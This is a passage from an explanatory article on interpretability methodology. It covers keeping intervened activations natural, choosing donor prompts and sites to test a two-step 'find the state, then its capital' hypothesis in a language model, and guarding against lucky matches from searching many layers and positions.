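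Grant and colleagues partly remedy this by training the map to keep altered states close to natural ones. In the sum example, if a swap should produce a partial sum of 9 and leave a third number of 5, training would move the altered state toward the average state on inputs such as 4, 5, 5 and 2, 7, 5. In an artificial task with ten classes, this reduced a measure of the distance between altered and natural states from 0.032 to 0.007, while interchange intervention accuracy stayed above 99%. In a 7-billion-parameter model based on Llama, adding this objective to the usual one with a small weight also reduced the distance without lowering accuracy.

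Maps that produced more natural states in the artificial task also worked better on classes they hadn't seen, which is a practical reason to prefer them. But Grant and colleagues warn that a smaller distance doesn't guarantee that a swap avoids unused routes. In the false carry, for example, the direction that pushes the output may be active on some ordinary inputs, and the altered state could then look natural.

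### Fixing the claim before the search

All these problems are worse when researchers choose part of the hypothesis after seeing which version succeeds. One hypothesis is that a language model names the capital of the state containing Dallas by first finding the state and then its capital. The variable is the state, with values such as Texas and California. A donor question about the capital of the state containing Oakland would be a poor choice, because its own answer, Sacramento, is also what the procedure predicts after the swap. A better donor question is "What is the largest city in the state containing Oakland?"

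| What the site carries | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| The state | Sacramento |
| The donor's finished answer | Los Angeles |
| Nothing the model uses, because it links Dallas directly to Austin | Austin |

The table leaves out the possibility that the site holds the city and not the state. In that case, copying Oakland would also lead to Sacramento, just as copying two separate numbers looked like copying their sum. If the model has worked out the state separately, some swap should change answers about the state but not answers about the city, such as which football team plays there. Without such a test, a researcher could place the first step several layers too early.

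The claim also needs a site for each end of the link. Suppose the claim is that the state is available at the position of "Dallas" after layer 10 and reaches the end of the prompt by layer 20. A swap at layer 10 should then change the state at the later site as well as the final answer. As Sutter and colleagues point out, DAS relies almost entirely on the output, so it doesn't by itself check for the change at the later site. Darade and Thorat's digit networks show why the link matters, since the expected intermediate results were readable at a position that didn't pass them on.

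Searching many sites makes a lucky match more likely. With 32 layers, five positions and four sizes of subspace, there are 640 possibilities. If all of them are useless and each matches half the time by chance, the best of 640 independent scores on 100 pairs would be around 65%. Testing the chosen site on new pairs removes the advantage it gained from the search.

The claim also has to specify the class of maps, because saying that a rotation of four coordinates finds the state at layer 10 is a much stronger claim than saying that some reversible function does. Running the same search on an untrained copy of the model, and with a false rule such as one that assigns cities to random states, would show how much the map can achieve by itself. The test inputs should also include cities that weren't used to train the map. A map that has only memorized that Oakland goes with Sacramento will fail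 on San Diego, as the flexible maps failed on new names.
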